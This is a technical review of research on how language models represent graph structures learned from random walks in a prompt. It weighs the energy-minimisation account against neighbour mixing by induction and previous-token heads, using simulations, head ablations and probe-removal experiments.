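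Park and colleagues rule out the trivial solution because the energy never reached zero and the words stayed apart in the plots. They also repeated the analysis with standardised activations (centred on their mean and divided by their standard deviation) and report similar but noisier curves. The fall in energy looks smaller after standardising. For the grid, the plotted energies run from roughly 0.01 to 0.05 before standardising and from roughly 0.09 to 0.13 afterwards. Some of the original fall may therefore reflect a general change in the size or spread of the activations.

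*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses the share in the last column, which avoids the problem of scale. For the 4×4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are linked, so activations unrelated to the grid would score about 0.2. The paper also measures the correlation between the distance between two words' activations and the number of steps between the words on the graph. The energy is computed only from linked words, whereas this correlation also reflects whether words far apart on the graph, such as *apple* and *phone*, have activations that are far apart.

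### The map appears before accuracy rises

In the plots for the grid, the words are still jumbled after 200 words of context, but by 1,400 they form a grid with the right neighbours. The ring is clear after 400 words. In the ring experiment, *apple* and *orange* are close together at layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits, but by layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, as in the graph. Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and found that accuracy reached about 0.90 after about 1,000 words.

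The effect appears in several models. Park and colleagues report similar results for four other models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and Lepori and colleagues replicated the effect in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, using grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. In some of their combinations of model and graph, however, the structure appeared early and then got worse. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes could recover the links from the activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five graph shapes, while probes on random vectors performed at chance.

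As the prompt got longer, the energy fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues found this order in all five models and on all three graphs. They take it to suggest that the model learns the graph's structure before it can make valid predictions. We would expect this order if the map made the predictions possible, but a single process could also produce both, with the map becoming visible after fewer examples.

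A later experiment doesn't show the same fall in energy. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B walks on a ring of 16 words and measured the energy relative to the overall spread of the activations. It was 0.785 after 200 words and 0.828 (± 0.076) after 1,400. Unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 on this measure, so linked words were already closer than chance at 200 words. The energy may have fallen before then, which would fit Park and colleagues' results. But between 200 and 1,400 words, the ring became much clearer in the PCA plot while the energy didn't fall, so the plot and the energy don't always measure the same thing.

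### The turning point and the size of the graph

Accuracy rises slowly at first and then steeply when plotted against the logarithm of the prompt's length. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where they meet as the turning point. Across grids of 25, 36, 64 and 144 words, the turning point came later on larger grids, increasing as a power of the grid's size.

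Park and colleagues suggest what they call a loose analogy with percolation, a topic in physics. When links are added at random between isolated points, the points form small clusters until, at a certain density of links, most of them suddenly join into one large cluster. The model's accuracy may rise sharply when the links it has registered join up in this way. Park and colleagues say that a proper test would need graphs differing in size by a factor of at least 100.

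The percolation analogy also fits the ring better than the grid. Pairs from the ring arrive in random order and can form separate clusters, but the links crossed by a walk on the grid are always connected to each other. Percolation could therefore apply to the grid only if the model misses or forgets some of the links.

But a turning point that moves with the size of the graph doesn't need such an explanation. Any method that has to see a word before it can predict the word's neighbours will take longer with more words. If the graph has $n$ words and each is equally likely at every position, the chance that a given word has already appeared reaches one half after about $0.69n$ words. This too is a power law, and on a logarithmic axis the curve also starts slowly and then steepens. Finding a power law therefore doesn't separate the explanations, though its exponent could help to do so.

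### Why low energy should look like a map

Park and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the model minimises an energy to find a representation that fits the data. They support it with a theorem about what PCA would show if the activations had minimal energy.

First, give each word a single number, and let $z$ be the list of these numbers, scaled to length 1. The first energy minimiser, $z^{(1)}$, is the list with the lowest energy. The second is the list with the lowest energy among those at right angles to the first, and so on:

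$$z^{(k)} = \arg\min_{\lVert z \rVert = 1} E_G(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \perp z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(k-1)}$$

For *apple – bird – car*, the first minimiser is $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, the trivial solution with zero energy. The second is $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which puts the words in the right order along a line. On a larger graph, the second and third minimisers give each word two coordinates, called a spectral embedding. Programs that draw graphs often use these coordinates because they place linked nodes near each other. They place the nodes of a ring on a circle, and those of a square grid in straight rows and columns that are somewhat closer together near the edges.

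Now take full activations, with one row of $H$ per word. Any such table is a sum of patterns across the words, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and its energy is

$$E_G(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E_G(u_k)$$

To keep the total energy low, the strongest pattern must have the least energy, the next strongest the next least, and so on. The three strongest patterns are therefore $z^{(1)}$, $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$, in that order. PCA first subtracts the average activation, which removes the constant pattern $z^{(1)}$, so its first two components are $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$, which form the map.

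Without any constraint, the energy is lowest when $H$ is all zeros, so the theorem assumes that the first few strengths stay above fixed positive minimums, all of them different. This forces the activations to vary in several directions, and the theorem shows that minimising the energy then turns those directions into a map. It doesn't explain why a model would keep that variation or reduce the energy. The converse doesn't hold either, since activations can form a map without anything having minimised their energy.

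The minimisers match the real activations well. The absolute cosine between each component and the corresponding minimiser was about 0.95 for the grid and 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, but only about 0.75 for the honeycomb. Two random patterns over 16 words would average about 0.2. The researchers used layer 10 for the ring because the ring was visible there, so the ring figures don't describe a typical layer.

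Two of the original researchers later argued against energy as the underlying cause. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), they point out that the hypothesis doesn't explain why the model would lower the energy, or why the energy stops well above zero when zero-energy solutions are easy to find. In their account, attention repeatedly averages over related words. This weakens patterns that differ sharply between linked words, such as the words' original meanings, and preserves patterns that change gradually across the graph. When they followed the activations through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the total energy fell but the energy in the most gradual patterns rose, which energy minimisation alone would not explain.

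Yang and colleagues also explain why the grid in the plots is more squashed at the edges than the spectral embedding is. Park and colleagues attributed this to the walk visiting the middle more often, but Yang and colleagues trace it to the averaging. Common words carry more weight in the average, so the model in effect works with a graph whose central links are stronger. Their calculation for that weighted graph closely matched the shape of the real plot. The calculation rests on a simplified model with assumed attention patterns, which they say account for more than 70% of the attention in the real model.

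### A shuffled week

The words on the grid have no particular relation to each other, so there is little existing structure to interfere with the new one. Days of the week are related, and earlier research had found that models arrange them in a circle, from Monday round to Sunday. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a different order, linking only days that aren't normally adjacent, and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from this ring.

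At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy calculated for the new links fell in the third and fourth components but not in the first two. The model's predictions changed more completely than its activations. At first it tended to predict the usual next or previous day, but it soon did this less, and with enough pairs it mostly followed the new ring. Park and colleagues conclude that the structure from the prompt is present in the activations but cannot dominate a strong structure from training.

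However, seven days are very few for this test. Once PCA has subtracted the average, seven points vary in at most six directions, or three planes. If the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the days form the ordinary circle in the first plane and circles with different orders in the other two. In the second plane, the order would typically be Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. This ring also links only days that aren't normally adjacent. If the new ring happened to use that order, components three and four could show it before the model had seen any pairs.

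An irregular order wouldn't have this problem. The fall in energy as the prompt gets longer suggests that the pairs had a real effect. A good control would be to plot the same components for prompts that use the days in random order, or to try several new rings and check whether the third and fourth components change with each one.

### Could the model just be copying?

A model could also predict valid neighbours without a map of the graph. If *bird* followed *apple* earlier in the walk, *bird* is a valid next word whenever *apple* appears again, and an induction circuit makes this kind of prediction. Park and colleagues call this the memorisation solution and compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy this solution would achieve.

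They assume that copying succeeds as soon as the current word has appeared once before. The chance that a randomly drawn word is not the current one is $(n-1)/n$, so the chance that the current word has appeared at least once among $l$ words is

$$p_1 = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

On a ring of 50 words, after 50 words of context, this gives $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$. Requiring two earlier appearances lowers the figure to about 0.26.

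The model's accuracy didn't follow either curve on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. Park and colleagues conclude that the memorisation solution can't explain the results and that the model is probably doing something more interesting. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, accuracy was generally below both curves.

But the curves describe a perfect copier, which gives all its probability to valid words after one or two sightings. A less reliable copier would fall below them, so a model that scores below the curves could still be copying. For example, a model might give valid neighbours a total probability of $s/(s+5)$ after seeing the current word $s$ times, because it still gives some weight to other words. This model would be purely copying, with no map, but it would score only 0.17 after one sighting, 0.5 after five, and 0.9 after 45.

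The formula also overestimates the chance in other ways. It treats the words as independent draws, but a walk tends to stay in one area for a while, so distant words may take longer to appear. On the ring, only a word's appearances in first place in a pair count, because a word in second place was followed by the start of an unrelated pair, and copying that wouldn't help. If $l$ is the number of words, 50 words contain 25 pairs, and the chance that the current word has already come first in one of them is $1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$ instead of 0.64.

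In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on 3×3 and 4×4 grids and improved the baseline by counting, in the walks themselves, how often the current word had already appeared with another word after it. They also interpret the curves more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible rather than how well a model can learn the graph. On that reading, the informative result would be a model that beats the one-sighting curve. For example, a model that has seen *apple bird* but nothing after *bird* might still give *apple* a high probability when it reaches *bird*. It could do this by inferring that the link goes both ways, but not by copying earlier successors.

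### What Park and colleagues conclude

They conclude that a prompt alone can change what a concept means to a language model. On their account, the model infers the hidden graph from examples and reorganises its representations to match, largely overriding the meanings it learned in training. This lets it predict valid next words. By the end of a long walk, the model represents *apple* less as a fruit than as the neighbour of *bird* and *house*. They connect this with conceptual role semantics, the philosophical theory that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts.

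They also see the falling energy as evidence that models perform a kind of optimisation while processing a prompt, as researchers had proposed for small models trained on problems such as regression. If so, a longer prompt could give a model new abilities, including the ability to build an internal model of a world from the prompt alone.

The claim that the structure comes from the prompt is well supported. The researchers placed the words at random, so the training text can't have contained the grid, and several groups have found the same map in different models. The claim about optimisation has less support. The formal hypothesis is only that the energy decays as the prompt gets longer, which many processes could cause.

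The claim that the model reorganises its representations in order to predict depends on what the mean activations measure. In a walk, the word before *apple* is always one of its neighbours in the graph, so if each word's activation simply mixes in information from the word before it, that alone could make the averages look like a map of the graph.

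## How averaging over neighbouring words can produce the map

Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the map is a by-product of copying. In this account, induction circuits predict the valid neighbours and also cause neighbour mixing, which produces the map once researchers average the activations.

### From one previous word to an average of the neighbours

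Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next, applying the same rule at every position (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, 2026). The copying therefore doesn't require any information about a grid.

In a walk on the 4×4 grid, however, each activation of *apple* contains a trace of either *bird* or *house*, its only neighbours. In a long walk, the two precede *apple* about equally often. Averaging over the occurrences of *apple* then gives roughly

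$$\text{apple} + \tfrac12\,\text{bird} + \tfrac12\,\text{house}$$

The average for *bird* likewise contains some *apple*, so the two averages overlap. The averages for *apple* and *phone*, which are in opposite corners of the grid, have nothing in common. Together, the averages reflect the layout of the grid, even though each activation contains a trace of only one neighbour.

Individual activations seem to contain such traces. Arditi plotted each activation from the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk separately, in the same two dimensions as the averages. The activations for *math* clustered by the preceding word. Those that followed *plane* tended to lie between the averages for *plane* and *math*, and those that followed *egg* lay between the averages for *egg* and *math*. The other word pairs showed the same pattern.

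### A grid from random vectors

To find out whether mixing is enough to produce a map, Arditi ran a simulation without a language model. Each of the 16 words got a random vector of 4,096 numbers, the length of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. A PCA plot of these vectors was a shapeless cloud. Arditi then added to each vector $e_i$ the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

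Here $N(i)$ is the set of words linked to word $i$. After this single step, the PCA plot showed a clear 4×4 grid.

A ring of ten words is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the words have independent random vectors with an expected squared length of 1. The expected squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2. Mixing gives

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12 e_{i-1} + \tfrac12 e_{i+1}$$

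For two linked words, part of each vector cancels:

$$\tilde e_i - \tilde e_{i+1} = \tfrac12\,(e_{i-1} + e_i - e_{i+1} - e_{i+2})$$

Each of the four halved vectors contributes ¼, so the expected squared distance between adjacent words is 1. Words two steps apart share one neighbour, whose vector cancels, so their expected squared distance is 2.5. Words further apart share no neighbours, so their expected squared distance is 3.

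PCA turns these distances into a ring. Any set of values around a ring is a sum of waves, where wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles on the way round. At every point on wave $k$, the average of the two neighbouring values is $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ times the value at that point. Mixing therefore multiplies the wave by $1+\cos(2\pi k/10)$ and gives it a variance of

$$\Big(1+\cos\frac{2\pi k}{10}\Big)^2$$

Wave 0 is the same for every word, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The variances of waves 1 to 5 are 3.27, 1.71, 0.48, 0.04 and 0. Waves 1 to 4 each come in two versions, a sine and a cosine, and each version has the variance listed, so the total variance is 11. The two versions of wave 1 account for 6.55 of that, or about 60%. A sine plotted against a cosine traces a circle, so the first two components show the ten words in the right order around a ring.

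| | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, linked words | 2 | 1 |
| Squared distance, two steps apart | 2 | 2.5 |
| Squared distance, three or more steps apart | 2 | 3 |
| Variance in the first two components | 22% | 60% |
| Dirichlet energy | 40 | 20 |
| Energy as a share of the sum over all pairs | 0.22 | 0.09 |

These are expected values, and real random vectors depart from them by chance. The departures shrink as the number of dimensions grows, which makes this artefact more reliable in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two independent random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. In ten dimensions it would be about ±0.3, and chance overlaps could easily spoil the ring.

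### Waves and arcs in other PCA plots

Researchers in other fields had already found that PCA produces regular shapes from data in which nearby points are similar. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studied a point that takes random steps through a high-dimensional space, with no graph or words involved. Other researchers had used PCA to plot how a neural network's parameters change during training, and had noticed that most of the variance was in the first two components.

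A purely random walk has the same property. With many steps and even more dimensions, component $k$'s share of the variance approaches $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is about 61% for the first component and 76% for the first two together. The position on component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, so plotting the first two components gives a smooth arc. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves very closely. The proof approximates a long walk as a closed loop because a loop's components are waves. The ring of words is already a loop, so its calculation doesn't need this approximation.

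Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss a similar problem in neuroscience in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. Shinn had described the problem that year in a paper on "phantom oscillations". Signals that are smooth in time or space can produce oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can have similar components, so it is hard to infer what produced a given component.

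In the map of the grid, words are next to their true neighbours, which a random walk without a graph could not produce, so the map isn't a phantom in quite this sense. The averages do contain information about the links. The simulation instead casts doubt on the explanation that the model reorganised its concepts.

### Why the energy doesn't separate the explanations

The original researchers treated falling Dirichlet energy as evidence that the model was learning the graph. Lepori and colleagues likewise take lower energy to mean that the model has learned representations better. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has internalised the links beyond what co-occurrence statistics alone would produce. They expect the activations to have no coherent graph structure if induction circuits are the whole explanation.

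One mixing step halves the energy on the ring of ten random vectors. The energy also falls by more than half as a share of the sum over all pairs, so the fall isn't just a change of scale. Lepori and colleagues' other measure, the correlation between activation distances and steps on the graph, rises from about zero to 0.82. An induction circuit includes previous-token heads, so it could produce all of these results without the model inferring anything about the graph as a whole.

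Both explanations predict the close match between the plotted components and the energy minimisers, so the match doesn't help us choose between them either. On a ring, the two versions of wave 1 have the least energy of any patterns except the constant one, and mixing amplifies them the most.

In the original ring experiment, only the second word of each pair followed a neighbour. The first word followed unrelated words, which average out over many pairs to much the same vector for every word. If each word comes second half the time, this halves the strength of the mixing, but the first two components still hold about 44% of the variance, so the pairs don't rule out neighbour mixing.

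We can use the energy to estimate how strong the mixing would have to be. With the normalised energy that Kowalyshyn and colleagues used, full-strength mixing of random vectors on a ring of 16 words gives 0.40, well below the 0.83 they measured in Llama after 1,400 words. Mixing a quarter as strong gives about 0.84. Even that should be enough for PCA to show a ring in 4,096 dimensions, because the ring only has to vary slightly more than the other patterns, and chance differences between patterns are small. This may be why their plot showed a clear ring when the energy was still fairly high.

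### Removing the heads

The simulation shows that mixing can produce a map, but not that it does so in Llama. To test whether it does, Arditi ablated attention heads, which he selected by running the model on sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. A head's previous-token score is its average attention to the position just before the current one. Its induction score is its average attention, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both scores, set the outputs of the top heads to zero, and measured accuracy on 16 walks.

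| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

Guessing would score about 0.19. Without the induction heads, accuracy was lower but kept rising as the prompt got longer, perhaps because weaker induction heads remained. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy levelled off as the prompt got longer.

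The most informative result came from removing the induction heads, which left the grid map in place but cut accuracy by more than half. The map therefore can't be sufficient for good predictions, but it could still be necessary if the induction heads use it. Removing the previous-token heads doesn't rule this out, because it damaged both the map and the accuracy. Arditi's account predicts this damage to both, but so does an account in which the model builds a map and then relies on it. Distinguishing the two accounts would require removing the map while leaving the heads in place, which later experiments tried to do.

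The random-head control is useful but not very strict. It averages four sets of 32 heads drawn from outside both top-32 lists, and some of those heads may do very little on this task. Removing heads from the same layers with equally large outputs would be a better comparison. Arditi also judged the grid from the plots and did not report a score.

### Which way the trace has to point

The simulation adds the neighbours' vectors unchanged, which Arditi acknowledges a real head can't do. A real head adds $W_OW_Vh_{t-1}$, where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous word's activation and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. $W_V$ compresses the activation, so a single head must lose some of the information, and $W_O$ then writes the result back, possibly in a different direction.

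This simplification matters. Suppose the heads preserved the size of the trace but wrote it in directions unrelated to the words' own vectors. The trace of *bird* in *apple* would then no longer resemble *bird*. On the ring of ten, the squared distance would be 3 between linked words and 2.5 between words two steps apart, because only the latter share a neighbour. Wave $k$ would have variance $1+\cos^2(2\pi k/10)$, which is greatest for wave 5. That wave alternates between high and low from word to word, so the first component would separate every second word from the rest, and the energy as a share of the sum over all pairs would rise slightly, from 0.22 to 0.23.

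Neighbour mixing therefore explains the map only if a word's trace points partly in the same direction as the word. The clusters for *math* suggest that it does, since the activations after *plane* were shifted towards the average for *plane*. But those clusters come from a plot that uses PCA axes to spread out the averages. A more direct test would be to measure the trace's direction in the full activations, or to compute it from the weights of the previous-token heads.

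### Why the map appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so mixing on its own should produce a map as soon as each word has appeared a few times. But in the original plots, the words were still jumbled after 200 words. Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete here. The researchers average over a window of fixed length, which contains about as many occurrences of each word after 200 words as after 1,400, so something in the activations themselves must change as the prompt gets longer.

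Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may fill this gap. The averaging they describe draws on the whole of the prompt. They divide a layer's attention into four kinds, directed at earlier occurrences of the same word, at occurrences of its neighbours, at any word, and at the first token of the prompt. If $z_x$ is the typical vector for word $x$ in one layer, the attention output in a long prompt approaches

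$$z'_x = \rho_A z_x + \rho_B \sum_y \frac{w_{xy}}{d_x}\,z_y + \text{(terms shared by all words)}$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours. The weights $w_{xy}/d_x$ add up to 1 and favour neighbours that occur more often. PCA subtracts the shared terms. What remains is the mixing step from Arditi's simulation with adjustable strengths, and it happens again in the next layer.

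Repeating the averaging makes the map stand out more. With equal shares on the ring of ten, the first two components hold 60% of the variance after one round, 77% after two and 93% after four. Yang and colleagues call this a bias towards low frequencies, meaning gradual patterns. The MLPs between the attention steps can transform the vectors in many ways without stopping the process, as long as they don't amplify rapidly changing patterns too much relative to gradual ones.

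The main version of the theory leaves out the residual stream, which carries each word's old vector forward and so adds 1 to $\rho_A$. Yang and colleagues point out that the residual stream slows the process but doesn't prevent it. For example, if a fifth of the attention goes to the same word and a fifth to its neighbours, the ring takes about four times as many layers to reach the same clarity as it would without the residual stream.

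The theory explains why the map might depend on prompt length. At position $k$, a word's activation can differ from its typical vector by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$. This limit falls by a factor of about 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 words, so each word's activations should become more alike as the prompt grows. But because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't predict when the map should appear.

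Some of Arditi's results fit the theory poorly. The theory requires heads to spread attention over a word's neighbours in proportion to how often each has occurred, whereas a previous-token head puts all its attention on one of them. If activations of the same word converge, they should also depend less on the preceding word, but those for *math* still formed separate clusters near the end of a 1,400-word walk. Yang and colleagues describe their attention patterns as a generalised form of induction heads, but the map remained when Arditi removed the 32 strongest induction heads. Weaker heads might have been enough to sustain the averaging.

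More than 70% of real attention fits the patterns Yang and colleagues assume, but that includes attention to the first token, which adds the same vector to every word and contributes nothing to the map. The combined figure doesn't show how large that part is. On a 4×4 grid, even attention spread evenly over the prompt would put about 28% on the current word and its neighbours.

If the model suppresses rapidly changing patterns, it should tolerate occasional errors in the walk. To test this, they made the walk jump to a random word with a probability of 1% at each step. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions consistently followed the graph, even though errors continued at the same rate in the prompt. The result agrees with the theory, but a model that only counts which words follow each word would also pass this test. After *apple* has occurred a hundred times, *bird* and *house*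 have each followed it about fifty times, and a wrong word only about once.

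## Tests of whether the model uses the map

Removing attention heads did not show whether the model's predictions depend on the map. Researchers have also removed the map's directions while leaving the heads in place, and given models tasks that require more than copying what followed the same word earlier in the prompt.

### Removing the map but keeping the heads

Jackransome took the first approach with Llama 3.1 8B and the original 4×4 grid. The plane in which PCA shows the grid shifts a little from one walk to the next, even when the words' positions on the grid stay the same. Jackransome therefore collected the first two components from each of ten walks, ran PCA on those 20 directions, and kept the top three components, which explained 93.3% of the variation. The table shows the average probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

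| Removed | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three map directions | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| The 32 heads and the map directions | 20% |

Chance is 18.8%. Jackransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how the heads help the model predict, rather than a by-product of the heads.

The random control is too weak to support this. Three random directions out of 4,096 hold on average 0.07% of an activation's variance, so removing them changes almost nothing. The map directions are the ones in which the words' averages vary most, and removing any directions with that much variance might do harm. A fairer control would remove the same amount of variance, for instance by removing enough later components of the same averages, which show no grid.

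Even with a matched control, removing the map directions could lower accuracy by making copying worse, whether or not the model uses the map. If neighbour mixing produces the map, each direction is a weighted sum of the 16 words' own vectors, with words from opposite sides of the grid at opposite ends. Removing a direction therefore removes part of what distinguishes *apple* from the other words, and an induction circuit has to recognise *apple* to find what followed it earlier.

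Another of jackransome's results suggests that the directions depend on the words in this way. When jackransome moved the same 16 words to new places on the grid, the new plane was barely aligned with the old one. If the model had a reusable pair of axes for rows and columns, the planes should have stayed similar. Jackransome had expected the same words to give similar planes, and attributes the difference to neighbour mixing.

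When jackransome removed only the top two previous-token heads together with the map directions, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the losses from removing the heads and the directions separately. Jackransome takes this as a sign that something besides those two heads helps build the map, but this could be weaker previous-token heads.

### Using the map after a delay or in a new task

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the map outside the walk that produced it. They call a representation inert in a context if it has no causal effect on the model's response there, even if a probe can decode it.

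The first test changed only where the walk appeared. In the prefilled condition, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, so the model continued it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the reply. The four open models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but did poorly in the instruction condition, even with longer walks of 1,500 words. Yet the map was about equally clear in both conditions, if anything slightly clearer in the instruction condition.

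A clear map is therefore not enough for good predictions, which agrees with what happened when Arditi removed the induction heads. Copying would also explain the failure. In the instruction condition, the current token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk, so an induction circuit can't look up that word's neighbours. But the result doesn't show that the map has no effect during the walk itself, where the models did well.

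The second test followed the walk with pairs of words related by a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and the model had to complete a new pair. Because the words are arbitrary, only the walk shows which word is two places below another. On 4×4 grids, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time, for both a one-step and a two-step rule.

Guessing gets close to that. Under the one-step rule, the answer always appeared next to the given word somewhere in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking one of the word's neighbours at random would be right 33.3% of the time on a 4×4 grid and 53.3% on a line of 16 words. They give no such figure for the two-step rule, but we can work it out for the 4×4 grid, where the rule has only eight valid pairs. Six of those pairs served as examples, and together with the question they use up 13 of the 16 words. A model that guessed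 among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

To check whether the models had failed because they didn't understand the rule, the researchers wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt. Some models then exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, so the examples were evidently enough to convey the rule. But written coordinates turn the task into simple arithmetic on numbers in the text, and the improvement therefore doesn't show that the models had failed because they couldn't access the map.

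Lepori and colleagues also found that the activations of words in the example pairs encoded the map less accurately than those of the same words in the walk. They interpret this as a failure to deploy the map. Neighbour mixing also predicts this lower accuracy, because the token before a word in an example pair is usually part of the prompt's layout rather than one of the word's neighbours on the grid.

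Four commercial reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers rechecked two Gemini models with the layout stated in the prompt, and both were almost always right.

### Demonstrations and a shuffled walk

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* kept the two-step rule but put complete worked examples before the question. Each had its own walk over 48 to 80 fruit names, example pairs and an answer. Each also placed the fruits differently, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one demonstration to the next. Accuracy improved with up to 32 demonstrations in models from several families.

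The researchers first checked whether the demonstrations made the map clearer. Their probe reduces each word's mean activation $h$ to two numbers, $z = W^\top h$ (four numbers for a grid whose edges wrap around), and predicts the probability of a link between words $u$ and $v$ from the distance between them:

$$p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert z_u - z_v\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $W$ and $\beta$ are learned during training. The probe looks for a flat map on which linked words are close together. In the middle layers of Qwen3 4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. But a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations scored only 0.71 on prompts with 16, so the map had moved. The paper concludes that demonstrations shift the map to directions that the model can use more easily.

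To test this causally, the researchers removed the probe's directions from every fruit in the final walk at every layer, trained a new probe, and repeated this for 20 rounds. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and rescaled the change to each word to the same length as in the main experiment. This control is much better than jackransome's. The table shows how much each removal lowered the log probability of the right answer on the 4×4 grid. A reduction of 0.1 means the answer became about 10% less likely.

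| Model | Map, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Map, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

The paper measures the model's use of the map by subtracting the random effect from the map effect. This difference grew with demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and significantly in 12. The growth came from the random effect, the control, which shrank in all 15 combinations. The map effect rose in eight and fell in seven, with an average change close to zero.

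The random change is not a fair control for general sensitivity. Activations vary very little in a random direction, so a change of matching length pushes them far outside their usual range. This is closer to adding noise than to removing information, and may be why the random change did more harm than removing the map in 14 of the 15 combinations without demonstrations. The unfair control weakens a possible reply from the researchers, that demonstrations make the model less sensitive to any disturbance and an unchanged map effect is therefore a relative increase. The map removal was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe for Qwen3 4B still scored around 0.7 in the middle layers, so the full effect of the map could be larger.

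In a simpler and more revealing experiment in the same paper, the researchers shuffled the fruits in the final walk but left the demonstrations and the example pairs unchanged. Every demonstration places the fruits differently, so shuffling removes all information about the final grid except how often each fruit appears. The Qwen3 models still did almost as well as before, so most of their improvement can't have come from a map of that grid.

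The demonstrations probably taught the models to eliminate words instead. With more demonstrations, models more often chose one of the three fruits not yet used in the pairs. Those choices were correct more often than the one-third expected from guessing, so elimination doesn't fully explain the results, but the smallest model beat that rate only modestly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* attributes the improvement in large part to elimination.

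Three closed models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba did clearly better with the intact walk than with the shuffled one, even though the prompt told them to answer without explaining. OpenAI's model, GPT-6.1 Terra, exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations. These models must have used the order of the walk, but not necessarily a map, because a model can also find a word two steps away by following two links in turn.

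### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed two graphs to distinguish copying from inference. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts made of 100-word segments, each generated by a walk on either a grid or a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words in different arrangements. When each graph supplied half of the segments, PCA showed both structures, which the researchers describe as lying in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

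They judged this from the plots and left measuring the angles to future work. They also say the geometry and the accuracy change together as the prompt gets longer, but their energy for the ring rose slightly instead of falling.

More importantly, neighbour mixing can produce two separate maps. Take ten words with random vectors again, and place them on two rings. The first links each word to the words one place away, and the second links it to the words three places away. If each ring supplies half of the prompt, the mean activation is roughly

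$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac14\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1} + e_{i-3} + e_{i+3})$$

This multiplies wave $k$ by $1+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi k/10)+\tfrac12\cos(6\pi k/10)$. Waves 1 and 3 then each have a variance of 1.56, waves 2 and 4 each have 0.56, and wave 5 has none. Wave 1 produces the first ring and wave 3 the second. The four strongest components hold 74% of the variance and contain both rings, which lie in perpendicular planes.

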